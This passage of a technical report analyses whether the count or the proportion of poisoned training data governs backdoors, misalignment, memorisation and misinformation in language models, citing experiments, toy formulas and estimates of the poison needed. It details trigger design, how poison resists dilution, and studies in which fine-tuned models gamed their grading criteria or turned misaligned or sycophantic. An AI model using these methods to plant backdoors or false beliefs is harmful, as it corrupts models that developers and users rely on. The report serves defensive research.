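Here R is the number of clean examples that bear on the trigger or topic, κ is the amount of poison needed to overcome each of them (about 0.02 for the optimised images), and N₀ is the amount needed to teach the behaviour when no clean examples counteract it. The formula is this reference's own summary, not a fitted result. For a rare trigger, R stays close to zero however large the corpus becomes, so the poison needed stays close to N₀, which is the count rule. If a topic takes up a steady share of the web, R grows with the corpus, and the proportion rule applies once κR is much larger than N₀. A trigger made of common words should fall between the two.

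### A one-weight model that contains both rules

The link between a trigger and the backdoor behavior can weaken even when no clean example contains the trigger. Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and training on clean data also accidentally interferes with the link. A toy model, worked out for this report, illustrates how this weakening affects the number of poisoned examples needed.

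Let w be the strength of the link between trigger and behaviour. At every step, w shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ stands for weight decay and interference combined. At each poisoned step it also gains ηg, where g is the push from one poisoned example. If N poisoned steps are spread evenly over a run of T steps, the average gain per step is ηgN/T and the loss per step is ηλw. Starting from zero, the strength at the end is

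w ≈ (N/T)(g/λ)(1 − e^(−ηλT))

The model retains the effect of an update for roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. In runs much shorter than this, ηλT is small and the last bracket is approximately ηλT. Both λ and T then cancel, leaving w ≈ ηgN, so only the number of poisoned steps matters. In much longer runs, the bracket is close to 1 and w ≈ (g/λ)(N/T), so only the proportion of steps that are poisoned matters.

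The table uses ηλ = 10⁻⁶, which gives a memory of a million steps. The last column shows the dilution exponent b that an experimenter would measure by slightly changing the run length.

| Training steps (T) | Strength kept, compared with no dilution | Poison needed, compared with no dilution | Dilution exponent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95% | 1.05 times | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1.6 times | 0.42 |
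| 10 million | 10% | 10 times | 1.00 |

The same backdoor in the same model would follow the count rule in a short run and the proportion rule in a very long one. An experiment with short runs could therefore measure an exponent near zero without showing what happens in long runs. If 250 documents are just enough in a run of 100,000 steps, then under the toy model about 2,200 are needed in a run 94 times as long, the factor by which Meta overtrained Llama 3 8B.

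Carlini and Terzis trained their image-text models with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.02, so ηλ is 4 × 10⁻⁶ from weight decay alone. Thirty passes through 3 million examples in batches of 1,024 take about 88,000 steps, and the formula then gives a backdoor that keeps 84% of its undiluted strength. A loss that small should matter only to an attack close to its threshold, which fits their finding that 75 poisoned examples began to fail on the largest datasets while 300 did not. The estimate is rough because their optimiser also used momentum, which raises the effective learning rate.

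The toy model does worse on a second check. Souly and colleagues found that about 100,000 clean examples removed a backdoor from Llama when all the poison came first. At their batch size of 32, that is roughly 3,100 steps. If the backdoor started out three times as strong as it needed to be, ηλT must be at least 1.1 over those steps for the backdoor to fall below the necessary strength. The toy model then requires 65% more poison in a run of that length than in a very short one, but the curve Souly and colleagues fitted to well-mixed poison rises by only about 13% between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. Mixed poison evidently resists dilution better than a single fading weight would. One possible reason is that a poisoned example restores a weakened link more easily than it creates a new one.

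Several other simplifications could affect the result. The push g is constant here, but in a real model it shrinks as the model learns the behaviour and probably varies with model size. Under plain gradient descent, doubling the batch size halves the push from one poisoned document, and developers often use larger batches for larger models. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size would cancel this effect. Adaptive optimisers, which language-model developers normally use, scale each parameter's update according to its recent gradients, so a poisoned document may cause an unusually large change in a parameter that clean data seldom changes. A single weight also cannot represent a network in which many parameters jointly learn to detect the trigger.

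### What rare facts reveal about forgetting

The toy model assumes that a link fades exponentially, losing the same fraction of its strength at every step. One way to check this is to study facts that appear only a few times in a corpus, because a language model must learn them from scattered mentions, much as it learns a backdoor.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each encounter with a fact raises the probability the model gives it, and that later training erodes the gain. The toy model follows the same pattern, except that forgetting in their experiments followed a power law. It was fast at first and then kept slowing, so there was no fixed memory length.

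The difference affects the scaling rule. If a contribution of age t shrinks in proportion to t^(−p), with p between 0 and 1, then adding up N evenly spaced contributions gives

w ≈ ηgN · T^(−p) / (1 − p)

and the threshold count grows as T^p. The forgetting exponent p then becomes the dilution exponent b, at every scale, with no switch from one rule to the other. With p = 0.1, doubling the run would require 7% more poison. This is again this reference's own arithmetic. It suggests that a small but persistent exponent is at least as plausible as the crossover in the toy model. The backdoor in Pythia, whose success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, also faded in this gradual way.

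Chang and colleagues also found that models that had trained on more data were not significantly better at acquiring and keeping facts, which again matches the results from the Pythia checkpoints. They found that larger batches made models forget less. Since batches grow with model size, this may help an attacker who targets larger models, although larger batches also hurt the attacker in another way.

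A model can learn a fact from a few mentions, but usually doesn't. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn back to their pretraining data, compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart. Models had newly learned about 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times between checkpoints, and had forgotten roughly 5% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, in checkpoints of the open model OLMo, the chance of correct recall rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. However, a fact's frequency in one corpus is both a count and a rate, so this result cannot show which matters.

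A model learns a backdoor reliably from 250 documents but misses most facts mentioned only a handful of times, partly because 250 is a larger number. Competition between similar facts may also contribute. A person's birthplace resembles thousands of other birthplaces, stated in the same kinds of sentence. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023) found that when a pretrained model learns something new, it loses more of its existing knowledge of closely related matters than of other matters. A rare trigger has no similar examples to compete with, and a behaviour like switching to German requires no new knowledge.

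### Theories of how a network learns the trigger

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, derive the effect of competition mathematically, for linear classifiers and idealised data with a bell-curve distribution. They represent the trigger as a shift of the input in some direction. For a small poison rate ε, their formula for how strongly the finished classifier responds to that direction simplifies to

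response ≈ constant × εm / (λ + τv)

where m is the strength of the trigger in training, v is how much the clean data varies in the trigger's direction, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and τ is a positive constant. The clean data appears in the denominator only through its variation in that one direction. The attack therefore works best in the direction where clean data varies least, since the classifier has little signal there to resist it. Flynn and colleagues also saw this in a deep image classifier with 5% of its training data poisoned.

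The response in this formula is still proportional to ε, so a lack of competition does not automatically lead to the count rule. This is because the mathematics describes a classifier that has completely minimised its average loss, which corresponds to the long-run limit of the toy model. But if λ and v are both close to zero, the simplified formula no longer applies, and ε almost cancels out of the full version. Since nothing else then determines the response, even a tiny share of poison does.

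*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* also uses bell-curve clean data, but its model is a neuron that can learn a new feature. Without feature learning, the trigger affects the neuron only by shifting the average poisoned input, and success depends on εm². With feature learning, the poison creates a dedicated detector that responds to the square of the trigger's strength, and success depends on εm⁴. An attacker with a hundredth as much poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong without feature learning, but only about 3.2 times as strong with it.

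The paper offers this as a mechanism for the near-constant poison count in language models, but its mathematics does not establish this. If the trigger's strength is fixed, keeping εm⁴ constant requires a constant poison rate, as the proportion rule predicts. Between the smallest and largest compute-optimal models of Souly and colleagues, the corpus grew 21.7-fold while the number of poisoned documents stayed the same. To keep εm⁴ constant, the trigger would have to become about 2.2 times as strong, but the attack worked without a stronger trigger. The paper's own experiments also used poison rates from 1% to 36% of one class, thousands of times higher than in pretraining. The theory does give a good reason why networks that learn features should be easier to backdoor than older theory, based on linear models, implied.

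*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) provides some direct evidence of such detectors. It tracked six backdoor attacks during training and found that poisoned inputs form separate sub-clusters in the network's internal representation. If a network separates poisoned inputs this way, training on clean inputs may do little to change how it treats the poisoned ones. But the separation could also be a result of learning the backdoor rather than the reason it resists dilution.

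### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke and colleagues showed in November 2026 that clean data can help the attacker, whereas under all of the accounts above it is neutral at best. They call this effect homeopathic learning. In their German-numbers experiment, one of several that show the effect, 5,000 poisoned lists did nothing until the researchers added clean lists.

The most worrying case is misalignment, meaning harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 short tasks. In the poisoned examples, the prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the marking, and the answers gamed the stated marking criterion. Developers use prompts like this in a technique called inoculation prompting, where they ask for the bad behaviour during training in the hope that the model won't show it when nobody asks. The clean examples paired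 an ordinary assistant prompt with the model's own answers to other tasks of the same kind.

| Training data | Misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.3% |
| 100% poisoned | 6.7% |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7% |

With the ordinary assistant prompt, the 20% mixture produced only 4.5% misaligned answers, so the inoculation prompt had become a trigger. A different prompt that resembled it produced 9.5%. Every training set had 970 examples, so the 20% mixture contained 194 poisoned ones. The researchers had cut both the number and the proportion of poisoned examples to a fifth, yet the effect more than doubled, which neither rule can explain.

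The effect appears in both a language model and an image classifier. In one experiment, the poisoned examples gave obsolete bird names from an 1838 book in reply to a user with a particular name. After training on 600 of these examples, Qwen3-8B took on a nineteenth-century persona in about 8% of its answers to that user's general questions. Adding 20,000 examples that gave other users current bird names raised this to 72%. In another experiment, a small image classifier learned to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 when they carried a white patch. With 500 poisoned images, it did the same to other patched digits only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 clean, unpatched images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, averaged over 20 runs. Adding 9,000 images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

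That last comparison shows that the clean data has to provide a contrast by resembling the poison in everything except the trigger and the behaviour. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean answers in the misalignment experiment with general instructions, the rate fell from 15.7% to 9.7%. With mathematics problems it fell to 6.0%, no higher than with poison alone.

They explain this with a regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers, say) and the trigger, so these examples don't determine which of the two goes with the behaviour. Because the task is the larger feature, attaching the behaviour to it takes a smaller change to the model, and a penalty on changing the model therefore favours the task. The model then behaves normally when the trigger appears without the task. Clean examples of the task without the behaviour rule out the task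 as the cue, so the behaviour becomes attached to the trigger instead.

In symbols, the share of the behaviour that the model shows when the trigger appears in an ordinary question is

share = 1 / (1 + K/n_p + K/(k + q·n_c))

with n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples. The value of q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison except for the trigger. The constants k and K express the penalty as a number of imaginary examples that show the task or the trigger without the behaviour. The table uses the illustrative values that Clarke and colleagues chose, k = 50 and K = 1,500.

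| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share of the behaviour shown |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, unrelated | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000, matching | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, matching | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000, matching | 25% |

With unlimited matching data, the share approaches 1/(1 + K/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their proportion. This count rule follows from treating the penalty as a fixed number of imaginary examples. In the classifiers of Flynn and colleagues, the penalty is added to the average loss, so it counts for more imaginary examples as the dataset grows, and the proportion matters again. Whether the number or the proportion matters therefore depends partly on whether the total pull against the trigger grows with the data, which can happen even when no clean example contains the trigger.

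The regression model does not explain why enough poisoned data can work without any clean data. Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, for example, learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone. The regression also leaves out the optimiser, even though Gemma never learned the German backdoor when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive kind. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) stress in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a summary of the study, that they used small models and datasets they had constructed themselves. Nearly all the language-model runs used adapter fine-tuning. The misalignment figure for each setting is the average of the highest score from each of three runs, and the researchers found that the model judging the nineteenth-century persona was lenient.

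Extra clean data probably would not strengthen an attack on pretraining in this way. A pretraining corpus already contains vast amounts of ordinary text without the trigger, and in the regression model most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand matching examples. Extra clean data also weakened the German-numbers backdoor when poison was scarce, as it would be in pretraining.

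## When does the proportion still decide?

When a backdoor uses a rare trigger, little of the clean data counteracts the poisoned examples. But a large part of the corpus counteracts them when the attacker wants to lower a model's general quality or spread a false belief about a common topic.

### Damage to ordinary performance

Halder and colleagues measured the loss of general quality in September 2026. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text and inserted poisoned documents at random positions. These documents contained gibberish in some runs and French translations of English text in others. The planned training length was 8.7 billion tokens for the smallest model and 39.9 billion for the largest. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same architecture, number of training tokens and learning-rate schedule. Halder and colleagues compared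 the two with

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of the clean model) − 1

measuring both perplexities on clean text that neither model had trained on. A Δ of 0.05 means that poisoning raised perplexity by 5%. The results roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where ε is the share of training tokens that are poisoned. If a is 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage. If a is 2, it does a hundredth.

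This law covers only performance on clean text, although the poisoned documents contained a trigger. A model could learn a backdoor perfectly and still have a Δ close to zero, and the models of Souly and colleagues came close to this. Halder and colleagues also used higher poison rates than backdoor researchers do, because they were studying overall degradation.

If C and a were the same for every model and corpus, the law would amount to the proportion rule. Choosing a level of damage and solving for the number of poisoned tokens gives

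N* = (Δ/C)^(1/a) · D

which grows in step with the corpus. But C and a both changed during training, and at the end of the planned training length both were higher for larger models. This does not simply make larger models more fragile. Suppose a larger model has twice the C of a smaller one, and an a of 1.3 instead of 1. It then suffers more damage only when poison exceeds about 10% of the tokens. Below that, the higher exponent outweighs the higher C, and the smaller model suffers more. (These values are illustrative.)

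A fit at a single point in training also can't show whether the rate or the number matters, because the corpus size is fixed. But the damage at a given rate changes as training continues and the number of poisoned tokens grows, so the rate alone isn't enough to predict the damage.

### What a fractional exponent implies

The fitted values of a are not whole numbers, which is surprising because a smooth loss would normally make a equal to 2. A model with one parameter shows why. Let θ be the parameter's distance from its best value on clean data. Near that point the clean loss is about ½hθ², where h is the curvature, and the poison adds a steady pull of strength g. Training on the mixture minimises

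(1 − ε)·½hθ² + εgθ

and for small ε the minimum is at θ ≈ −εg/h. The parameter moves in proportion to the poison rate. But the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small move costs very little:

rise in clean loss ≈ ½hθ² ≈ ε²g²/(2h)

Halder and colleagues prove the same result for any number of parameters, if the loss has a power series around a proper minimum. Stopping training before it reaches the minimum adds a term proportional to ε, because the loss still has a slope at the stopping point. This term could explain an exponent of 1, but not a fractional exponent.

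They attribute a fractional exponent to heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the useful signal. Suppose the chance of a value above u falls as u^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme values. Clipping every value at some level τ limits the influence of extreme poison, but it also discards signal from rare clean examples. As τ rises, the lost signal shrinks as τ^(−(q−1)), while the influence of the poison grows as ετ. The best τ makes these two errors equal, which gives τ = ε^(−1/q). Each error is then proportional to ε^(1−1/q), and squaring it gives a = 2 − 2/q.

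This assumes plenty of data for every feature the model has to learn. When there are only a few examples per feature, the result is a = q/(q + 2).

| Tail exponent q | a with ample data | a with few examples per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Very large (no heavy tail) | 2 | 1 |

Simulations of the simplified model matched these formulas for values of q from 1.5 to 4. The two columns differ because ample data gives every feature many clean examples, which average down the effect of any poisoned one. When data is scarce, some features have almost no clean examples, and a single poisoned example can ruin them. A rare trigger likewise has few clean examples to correct it, which may be why clean data protects a model's general quality better than it protects against backdoors.

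The connection to real language models is less secure. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like clipping, because the model learns quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly where it is nearly flat. They measured the curvature of a model with 168 million parameters after 3 billion tokens and found a heavy tail of nearly flat directions. Their theory predicts that a starts near 1, then rises in larger models and falls in smaller ones, which agrees with the steeper slopes they saw in larger models. However, deriving the observed law from the curvature requires several assumptions that they leave for future work to establish. They also warn that the law may not hold at very low poison rates.

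### When the data is only noisy

An earlier scaling law makes it possible to separate the rate from the number, because the experiments behind it varied the size of the corpus and the share of bad data independently. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality term to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/P^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ)

Here Q is the share of samples that are clean. The study trained small language models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, with half of the tokens replaced by random ones in 0% to 50% of the samples. It ran each setting three times, for a total of 63 runs. The fitted values of β and γ were both about 0.40. For English-to-German translation, β was about 0.25 and γ about 0.17.

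Subramanyam and colleagues interpret a γ below 1 as a sign that models tolerate moderate corruption better than standard theory predicts. For language modelling, though, the exponents β and γ are almost equal, so the data term is very nearly B/(D·Q)^0.4, and D·Q is just the amount of clean text. A corpus with 10% noisy samples was worth about as much as one with those samples removed. The noise wasted training, but did no further harm. (In translation, noisy samples kept some of their value.)

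The table shows the language-modelling formula applied to three cases. The calculations are original to this report, and the last row is an extrapolation well below the lowest noise level in the experiments.

| Corpus | Share of samples that are noisy | Text in noisy samples | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 10% | 10 million tokens | 0.042 |
| 10 billion tokens | 10% | 1 billion tokens | 0.0068 |
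| 10 billion tokens | 0.1% | 10 million tokens | 0.00006 |

Keeping the amount of noisy text at 10 million tokens while the corpus grows a hundredfold cuts the damage by a factor of more than 600, so the count rule is badly wrong for this kind of harm. The proportion rule is also wrong, since the same 10% share does about a sixth of the damage in the larger corpus. Useless text does less harm when the model has plenty of other data. For a small share of noise, the formula makes the rise in loss proportional to εD^(−0.4). The amount of noise needed for a given rise therefore grows as D^1.4, which means the dilution exponent b is about 1.4.

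Random noise is a weak attack, and these experiments used only one model size per task. Still, the result suggests that part of the damage in Halder and colleagues' experiments came from training on less clean text. Their poisoned and clean models trained on the same total number of tokens, so every poisoned token replaced a clean one.

### Passages learned by heart

Clean data can also weaken what a model has learned without contradicting it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions into pretraining data to study memorisation. They assigned each text at random to appear between 0 and 256 times, and removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus to keep the counts accurate. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The inserted texts were identical in both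 corpora and came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

On nearly all the tests, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised a text less well than the one trained on 100 billion, after the same number of repeats. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk of memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend using larger corpora to protect sensitive data.

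This result shows that memorisation doesn't depend only on the number of repeats, but it doesn't establish that only the proportion matters. If it did, 256 repeats in the larger corpus would have the same effect as about 51 in the smaller one. A weaker effect at equal counts fits any dilution exponent above zero, whether 0.2 or 1.

Most of the inserted biographies were synthetic, so the clean corpus contained nothing about the people in them. Book passages provide a further check, because popular books are discussed more on the web than obscure ones. The 1-billion-parameter model memorised passages from both kinds of book about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter model did only slightly better on the popular ones. Gradual forgetting therefore seems a more likely cause of the dilution than competition from related text. With 256 repeats, the average gap between consecutive copies is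 about 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and nearly 2 billion in the larger, which gives the model more time to forget.

Six further runs by Wei and colleagues support this. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens but inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model did not retain them. When they came in the last quarter, it retained more than a model trained on them throughout. The number and the proportion were the same in these runs, so neither explains the difference.

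These findings seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who saw no sign of dilution when they increased the corpus fourfold at a fixed model size. A difference in measurement may explain some of the conflict. Wei and colleagues recorded the probability the model assigned to each text, which can reveal a small weakening. Souly and colleagues mainly recorded whether an attack passed a threshold, at only three poison counts. The tasks also differ. To recite a passage, the model must get a long series of specific tokens right, while a gibberish backdoor only requires it to connect one trigger with one broad change in its output.

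The *Hubble* models are also much closer to released models in how heavily they were trained. At 500 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model had about 22 times its compute-optimal amount of data, and the 8-billion-parameter model about 3.7 times. If backdoors fade as memorised text does, overtraining would partly protect against them. Larger models also memorised texts after fewer repeats, so increasing model size and data together could hide the effect of dilution, as might have happened in the backdoor experiments.

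### False medical claims

The best-known experiment on false beliefs is by Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and produced models that could endanger patients, according to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of the study.

Reports of the study usually give the amount of poison as a percentage. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This was 1 million tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles. TechSpot reported that at 0.001%, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The 7% figure is hard to interpret without the error rate of an unpoisoned model.

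Alber and colleagues also made an estimate for a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. In a passage that TechSpot quotes, they say that poisoning it would require 40,000 articles costing less than $100 to generate. At 500 tokens each, those articles contain 20 million tokens, which is again 0.001% of the corpus. They therefore assume that the number of poisoned articles needed grows in proportion to the corpus. The table shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption. It leaves out any effect of model size, and all its figures except the starting point and the 40,000 were calculated for this report.

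| Corpus | Articles needed if b = 1 (proportion rule) | If b = 0.5 | If b = 0 (count rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 trillion tokens | 40,000 | about 8,900 | 2,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 300,000 | about 24,500 | 2,000 |

The reported results can't show whether the proportion or the number of poisoned articles matters. TechSpot describes the researchers lowering the percentage of misinformation step by step, and in a corpus of constant size this lowers the number of poisoned articles by the same factor. To separate the two, someone would have to plant the same 2,000 articles in corpora of several sizes and ask the resulting models the same medical questions.

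The closest experiment of that kind is Graf and colleagues' work on brand preferences, where the amount of poison mattered more than its share. But far more web pages discuss vaccines than compare those companies, so the image-generation experiments of Shan and colleagues may be a better guide. If poisoning works the same way for medical claims as for the subjects of those images, it depends on misinformation's share of the text about vaccines, not of the whole corpus. That share would stay about the same as a general web crawl grew, but it could fall sharply if a developer added a large collection of medical journals.

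### Broad changes of character

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Because the effect shows up on ordinary questions, good answers to such questions in the training data should counteract it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this at OpenAI by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad ones in different proportions. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples (1,500) were bad. With insecure code, it took 75% (4,500). These shares are far higher than those needed to plant a backdoor. But because the total was fixed, as in PoisonBench, we can't tell from the results whether the number or the share was responsible. A direct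 test would put the 1,500 bad health examples into a set of 60,000 and see whether the misalignment disappeared.

Wang and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with crude or malicious characters. Artificially strengthening this pattern makes a model misbehave. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the clean data kept the models' score on the misalignment test at zero, but it did not entirely prevent the internal change, and the pattern was already noticeably more active.

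Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such models can still misbehave in certain contexts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful chat, then tested the models on general questions. In one version, they also told the models to format their answers as Python code, which made the questions resemble the harmful training data.

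| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, ordinary questions | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A small amount of clean chat data kept misalignment close to zero on ordinary questions. In the code format, cutting the share of harmful data from 90% to 20% barely lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers and lowered GPT-4.1's by only about a quarter. Some misalignment remained even when only 5% of the data was harmful. In effect, the clean data had turned poisoning without a trigger into something like a backdoor, with the code format as the trigger. Two of the same researchers later studied a related pattern, homeopathic learning.

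The trend was also less regular on individual questions than on average. On some questions, misalignment in the code format peaked at an intermediate share of harmful data and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the differences between shares were too large to be due to chance.

They got a similar result with 6,000 recipes, in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions mentioned the sea or fishing, it gave misaligned answers up to 8.7% of the time, depending on the question.

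The type of clean data matters as well as the amount. Wang and colleagues found that 25% secure code did not fully prevent misalignment from insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues found that 10% helpful chat almost entirely prevented it. The two teams used different questions and graders, so the comparison is rough. One likely reason for the gap is that chat resembles the test questions more closely than code does.

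Mixing in chat data doesn't always help much. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a 2025 paper on detecting what a model was fine-tuned on, mixed unrelated chat into harmful data about finance, medicine and sport. This reduced misalignment slightly for some subjects but never eliminated it, and the subject made much more difference than the mixing. Insecure code looks so unlike a conversation that a model can easily learn to misbehave only when writing code. Bad medical advice already looks like a conversation, so the model has less to distinguish it from ordinary chat. That would also explain why Wang and colleagues needed a smaller share of bad health advice than of insecure code.

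Individual harmful examples also differ greatly in their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the harmful examples could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers removed. Two datasets with the same number and share of harmful examples can therefore produce quite different models.

Some researchers have looked for a threshold number without adding any clean data. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained one copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with users' false statements. They had this model write sequences of random-looking numbers, then fine-tuned a well-behaved copy on 100 to 8,000 of them. With 250 sequences, the second copy's sycophancy rate jumped by more than 50 percentage points to about 94%, and it stayed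 within about 10 points of that level as the number of sequences increased.

The match with the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues is a coincidence. Vir and Bhatnagar tested 100, 250 and 500 sequences, so the true threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250. The jump shows that a certain amount of poisoned training was necessary, but because every training example was poisoned, it doesn't show whether clean data would have raised that amount. The measurement is also crude. A small program judged sycophancy by how similar two texts were, and a reply that agrees with a false statement can share most of its words with one that corrects it.

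### Which measure fits which outcome

The table brings together the evidence on each type of outcome, including results from earlier sections.

| Outcome | Does clean data compete? | What best predicts success | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | Very little | Number of poisoned examples, for a given training recipe | Strong up to 13 billion parameters, but weak for heavily overtrained models |
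| Lower general quality | Yes, nearly all of it | Poison rate, adjusted for model size and amount of training | Moderate: controlled experiments, but with small models and high poison rates |
| Memorised text | Yes, mainly through forgetting | Number of repeats together with corpus size and timing | Strong that dilution occurs, weak on how fast |
| Wrong image for an ordinary word | Yes, if it shows the same subject | Poison as a share of related images | Strong for models trained on about a million images |
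| One chosen image put in the wrong class, without a trigger | Yes | Roughly the poison rate for one attack, and neither measure for another | Moderate: small datasets and older methods |
| Mild preference between two brands | Little | Closer to the number than the rate | Moderate: one set of experiments, up to 1.3 billion parameters |
| False belief about a well-covered topic | Probably | Unknown, but perhaps poison as a share of text on the topic | Weak: no experiment has separated number from rate |
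| Misalignment on ordinary questions | Often, depending on its type | Share and type of harmful data, with the number not tested separately | Moderate that clean data helps, weak on which rule applies |
| Misalignment in contexts that resemble the poison | Only partly | Neither measure alone | Moderate: several datasets and models |
| Sycophancy passed on through number sequences | Not tested | Unknown | Weak: one small model and no clean data |

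## What does learning theory say about how much poison a learner can tolerate?

Theorists began studying corrupted training data decades before the first poisoning of a chatbot, and they nearly always measured the corruption as a proportion. Their results apply to every learner, meaning any procedure that turns training examples into predictions, so no defence can beat the limits they set. These results seem to contradict the backdoor experiments. In theory, a good learner tolerates more poisoned examples as its dataset grows, but in the experiments the number needed to plant a backdoor barely changed.

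In the formulas here, N is the total number of training examples, as in much of the theoretical literature, and ε is still the poison rate, the fraction of examples that are poisoned.

### Limits on average error

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, analysed learners that sort inputs into two classes. Each training example has a probability ε of coming from an attacker who knows the correct rule and has unlimited computing power. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate below

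ε / (1 − ε)

however much data it has. With 10% poison, the floor is about 11%.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose a spam filter has to learn whether invoices are spam and surveys are legitimate, or the reverse. Its training data includes 1,000 messages marked as spam: 800 obvious scams, 100 invoices and 100 surveys. The attacker planted either the invoices or the surveys, whichever are actually legitimate, and the filter cannot tell which. The messages marked as legitimate are just as ambiguous. Whatever the filter decides, it will misjudge a ninth of the genuine spam or a ninth of the legitimate mail in at least one of the two situations. Even a million messages in the same proportions would not help it tell the two situations apart.

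Good learners can get fairly close to this floor. With finitely many possible rules and enough data, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples keeps the error to about four times the poison rate, although finding that rule may take impractically long. Random mistakes are much easier to handle. Kearns and Li cite earlier work showing that, for some kinds of rule, a learner can cope with random errors in nearly half the labels.

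Theorists also distinguish attackers by which examples they can corrupt. In Kearns and Li's "malicious noise" model, these examples are picked at random. Under "nasty noise", the attacker picks them and can destroy the most informative clean examples. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two models for learners with limited computing power. Someone who posts pages on the web is closer to Kearns and Li's weaker attacker, since they can add text but seldom remove anyone else's.

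Statisticians reached a similar limit for estimating quantities such as an average. They use a model that *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) traces to work by Huber in the 1960s. A share 1 − ε of the data comes from the true distribution, and the rest can come from anywhere. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) explains that an attacker can make two distributions indistinguishable if the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most ε/(1 − ε), the same expression as before. When someone estimates the average of p quantities from N examples, the squared error is at least of the order of

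the larger of p/N and ε²

More data reduces p/N but not ε². For a single quantity with 1% poison, extra data stops helping much after about 10,000 examples.

For bell-curve data, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) puts the floor more exactly, at about 1.25ε standard deviations. No method can guarantee a smaller error, and the median achieves this one. The ordinary average does far worse, because a single extreme value can shift it as far as the attacker likes, however many clean values there are. An attacker has to control about half of the data to shift the median without limit. Whether the number or the proportion of poisoned values matters can therefore depend on the method, even when the data is the same.

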